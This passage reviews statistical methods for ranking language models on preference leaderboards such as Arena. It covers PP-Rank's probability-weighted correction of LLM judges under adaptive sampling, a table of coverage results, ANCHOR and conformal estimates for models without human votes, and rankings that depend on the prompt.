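The simulation generates votes in a way that makes the judges look more useful than they would be in practice. For each comparison, the program draws one random number between 0 and 1. The model shown first wins the human vote if the number is below twice its true win rate, and wins the judge's vote if the number is below twice the win rate that the judge would give it. If these thresholds are 0.50 and 0.55, the votes differ only when the number falls between them, so people and the judge agree 95% of the time, and the correlation ρ between their votes is about 0.9. With a separate draw for each vote, they would agree half the time and ρ would be zero. For real votes, ρ lies between these two values because some answers are clearly better than others, but in Han and Kim's figures it is much closer to zero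 for two recent judges. The shared draw therefore exaggerates how many human votes a judge can save. The test of coverage is still valid, since the guarantee holds for any ρ.

In the simulation, the model shown first also has the same chance of winning against every opponent, and the model shown second never wins. The results therefore don't show what happens when some pairs are compared more often than others.

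### Why the choice of opponents matters

Suppose model A beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time. If A faces B and C equally often, it wins 72.5% of its comparisons. If nine in ten of its comparisons are against B, it wins only 58.5%. A weaker model that mostly faces weak opponents could easily win a larger share and rank above A, and collecting more votes in the same proportions would not correct the ranking.

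The 2024 method pools all of a model's comparisons in this way, which is correct only if the model is compared with every rival equally often. Chatzi and colleagues balanced the pairs in all their experiments, but live platforms often don't. Sargent and colleagues simulated one version of Arena's 2025 sampling rule, in which two models from the top 30% are nine times as likely to be compared as two models from the rest.

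If a platform fixed these proportions in advance, an analyst could calculate A's win rate against each rival and average the rates. Adaptive sampling is harder to correct because the number of votes on a pair depends on earlier results. Suppose a platform rarely shows models that lose their first few comparisons. A model with an unlucky start keeps its poor record, while one with a lucky start receives many more votes, which bring its win rate closer to the true value. On average, the models look worse than they are.

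Platforms accept this complication because adaptive sampling makes better use of people's time. In a simulation by Sargent and colleagues with ten models and 10,000 votes, choosing pairs at random correctly established which model was best in 38% of runs. Concentrating on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding an LLM judge raised it to 74%.

### Weighting votes by their probability

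Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, corrects for unequal sampling by dividing each vote by the probability that the platform chose that pair. In the example, suppose A has 90 comparisons against B and 10 against C, and wins the expected average of 49.5 and 9. Dividing by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 55 wins out of 100 against B and 90 out of 100 against C. The total is 145 out of 200, or 72.5%, the correct win rate.

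PP-Rank applies the same weights when it corrects the judge. For a single pair of models, its estimate of how often people prefer the first is approximately

λ × (judge's average on extra prompts) + (1/T) × the sum, over human votes on this pair, of (human vote − λ × judge's vote) / π

where T is the total number of human votes on all pairs and π is the probability of choosing this pair at the time of the vote. The judge weight λ can differ from pair to pair, so a judge that misreads one pair can still help with the others.

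The method usually combines these results into Bradley–Terry scores, giving every pair equal weight. Without equal weighting, the scores would depend on how pairs are sampled wherever the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fit people's preferences. Two platforms with identical users could then publish different rankings, even with unlimited votes.

A drawback of the weights is that a few odd votes on a rare pair can move the result considerably. In the example, one vote on A against C counts as much as nine votes on A against B. PP-Rank also requires that the platform's selection probabilities are known and stay above some minimum, and that its sampling policy settles down over time.

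Its rank-sets come from confidence intervals for the differences between models' scores. Much like Tukey's intervals, these are just wide enough to hold for all pairs at once, so they are less conservative than the 2024 confidence ellipsoid.

### Coverage under adaptive sampling

To test PP-Rank, Sargent and colleagues used a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with answers from ten models. Ten LLM judges had scored every answer, and the researchers averaged these scores to form a single judge. They simulated human votes with a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B. Each run used 10,000 of these votes and the judge's predictions on another 30,000 prompts. The researchers calculated the true scores from every comparison in the collection.

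The simulations compared PP-Rank with PPI++, the form of prediction-powered inference that the 2024 method uses, under four sampling policies. Each policy chose a random pair of models 10% of the time. Otherwise, the first policy chose among the five current leaders, the second favoured models with similar scores, and the other two imitated Arena's rules from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the lowest coverage among the 45 pairs, where coverage is how often a nominal 90% interval for the difference between two models' scores contained the true difference.

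| Sampling policy | Human votes, unweighted | Human votes, weighted | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current top five | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Similar scores | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Arena 2024 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arena 2025 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

PP-Rank's 0.87–0.88 is close to what intervals with exactly 0.90 coverage would produce. Each figure is the lowest of 45 coverage rates measured over 1,000 runs, so chance alone would put it near 0.88. PPI++ did well only under the 2024 rule, which spreads votes almost evenly over the pairs.

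Under the other three policies, PPI++ was worse than the unweighted human votes alone, probably because its correction no longer cancels the judge's bias. PPI++ measures the judge's errors mainly on the pairs that the platform favours, then applies the correction to judge votes on all pairs. Adding the judge's votes also narrows the intervals, so they miss the truth more often.

These results are for estimates of Bradley–Terry score differences, not for the 2024 rank-sets. Sargent and colleagues also tested intervals for win rates, which are closer to the 2024 method, and the unweighted methods again lost coverage as sampling became more adaptive. The rank-sets would probably lose less coverage than the intervals, because an error in a score doesn't always change the order of the models and the ellipsoid is conservative. But with a large enough sample, the rank-sets could still be narrow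 and exclude the true ranks.

### What the judge adds

When sampling favoured the current top five, PP-Rank cut the mean squared error of the scores by 36% compared with weighted human votes alone, about the same reduction as collecting 55% more human votes. The average confidence interval narrowed by only 19%, because its width scales with the square root of the mean squared error. The average rank-set shrank by only 10%, from 2.07 to 1.87, because a rank-set changes only when an interval becomes narrow enough to exclude zero, and many improvements in the scores don't achieve this.

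The gains were larger for some questions leaderboard readers might ask. Sargent and colleagues looked at ten moderately difficult statements about which models were in the top or bottom few places. On average, human votes alone settled a statement in 53% of runs, and PP-Rank settled it in 69%. The estimated order of all ten models was exactly right in 36% of runs with PP-Rank, compared with 29% with human votes alone.

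The judge would probably be less useful with real voters, because two people may disagree about the same two answers, while the reward model always gives the same verdict. Sargent and colleagues also used the same reward model's labels, on prompts kept out of the main test, to tune how the judge's scores became predicted votes.

### Why people must keep voting

Sargent and colleagues proved that when people's votes are noisy, a platform loses precision if it stops asking people about some pairs of models. If the probability of choosing a pair falls towards zero, the error in any well-behaved estimate of people's preference between those two models can't shrink at the usual rate, in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of votes. This holds for any fixed judge, however good, because only human votes on the pair can show how the judge's verdicts differ from people's.

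For example, suppose the chance of choosing a given pair falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of votes so far. Collecting 100 times as many votes overall then gives that pair only 10 times as many, so its error shrinks by a factor of about three. With a constant share of the votes, it would shrink by a factor of ten. The only exception Sargent and colleagues describe is a judge that predicts every human vote perfectly.

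On a large leaderboard, a constant share for every pair can still be tiny. If Arena had devoted 10% of the 9.2 million votes on its text board to pairs chosen at random, each of the 90,951 pairs would have received about ten votes. That is too few to assess a pair by itself, though each model would have had over 4,000 votes across all its opponents.

A judge can reduce the share of votes that must go to randomly chosen pairs. Sargent and colleagues simulated four models costing between $0.07 and $40 per million tokens. Their policy compared the two cheapest models except when it sampled a pair at random. PP-Rank reduced random sampling as far as it could without losing precision. A perfect judge cut the total cost by 53%, and a judge whose predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with people's true preference probabilities cut it by 41%. At a correlation of 0.71 the saving was 14%, and at 0.32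 it was 2%.

### Models without human votes

PP-Rank, like the 2024 method, needs human votes on every model. ANCHOR, the method that Zhou and colleagues built for new models without any, describes each judge by the equation

log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = c × (a − b) + (bias for A's answer − bias for B's answer)

where a and b are the models' human-based Bradley–Terry scores and c is the judge's sensitivity to the gap between them. The biases depend on features of the answers, such as their length. ANCHOR learns c and the biases from older models, then looks for the score that best explains the judges' votes on the new one.

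The number of human votes limits the precision of this score, however many judge votes there are. Doubling all the human-based scores and halving every judge's sensitivity would leave the judges' votes unchanged, so only human votes can determine the scale. This matters less for the ranking, because when the new model and an older one are equally good, the gap between their scores is zero on any scale, and more judge votes keep making the comparison more precise.

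Zhou and colleagues tested ANCHOR on Chatbot Arena data by hiding the human votes on each of 20 models in turn. On average, ANCHOR placed the hidden model 0.55 positions from its human-based rank, compared with 0.85 for a version of the 2024 method that they had adapted to work without human votes on the new model. ANCHOR's 95% score intervals contained the human-based score for only 14 of the 20 models. The intervals did not allow for errors in the human-based scores, which may explain part of the shortfall.

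Kargi and Salinas also estimate the score that people would give a new model, but they don't model the judge's biases in detail. They use conformal prediction, which sets a margin of error from the size of past errors. For each model that already has human votes, they take the difference between the judge-based and human-based scores and divide it by the standard error of the judge-based score. In their main test they did this for 27 models and used the 26th smallest result as the multiplier. The interval for a new model is its judge-based score plus or minus the multiplier times that score's standard error.

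With simple wins, losses and ties, the judges' scores were wrong by 45.9 points on average, similar to the 54 points that *JudgeArena* (2026) reports for its default judge. Using the strength of each preference reduced this error and made the intervals much narrower. The 90% intervals then contained the human-based score for 92–96% of the test models, depending on the judge. Their typical widths were still between 74 and 143 points, too wide to separate models with similar scores.

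The conformal guarantee applies to one new model at a time, not to a whole ranking, and assumes that the new model resembles the models used to set the margin. When Kargi and Salinas reused the margin on a newer set of Arena models, coverage fell to 71%. Recalculating the margin with human votes on some of the newer models brought coverage back to 94%.

### Rankings for particular prompts

All these methods average over prompts, so a model's rank may not apply to a particular kind of task. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) let each model's Bradley–Terry score change with features of the prompt. They use only human votes and build rank-sets from the differences between models' scores for a given type of prompt.

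In their analysis of ten models on Arena, Grok-4 ranked last for complex coding prompts and first for creative ones, and each range covered a single position. Qwen-Max's range was 1–3 for coding and 4–10 for creative work. These are separate 95% ranges for each model, so the chance that all ten are right may be well below 95%. The calculation also adds up the effects of a prompt's categories and ignores any interaction between them.

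Avelar Menendez and colleagues calculated rank ranges by prompt length that hold for all models at once. Among five older models, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first and Vicuna-7b clearly last for prompts of 14 to 87 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model's range ran from first to fifth. The method assumes that each model's score changes linearly with prompt length, and the votes could not establish which model's line was steeper, so the wide ranges do not show that the models are equally good at long prompts.
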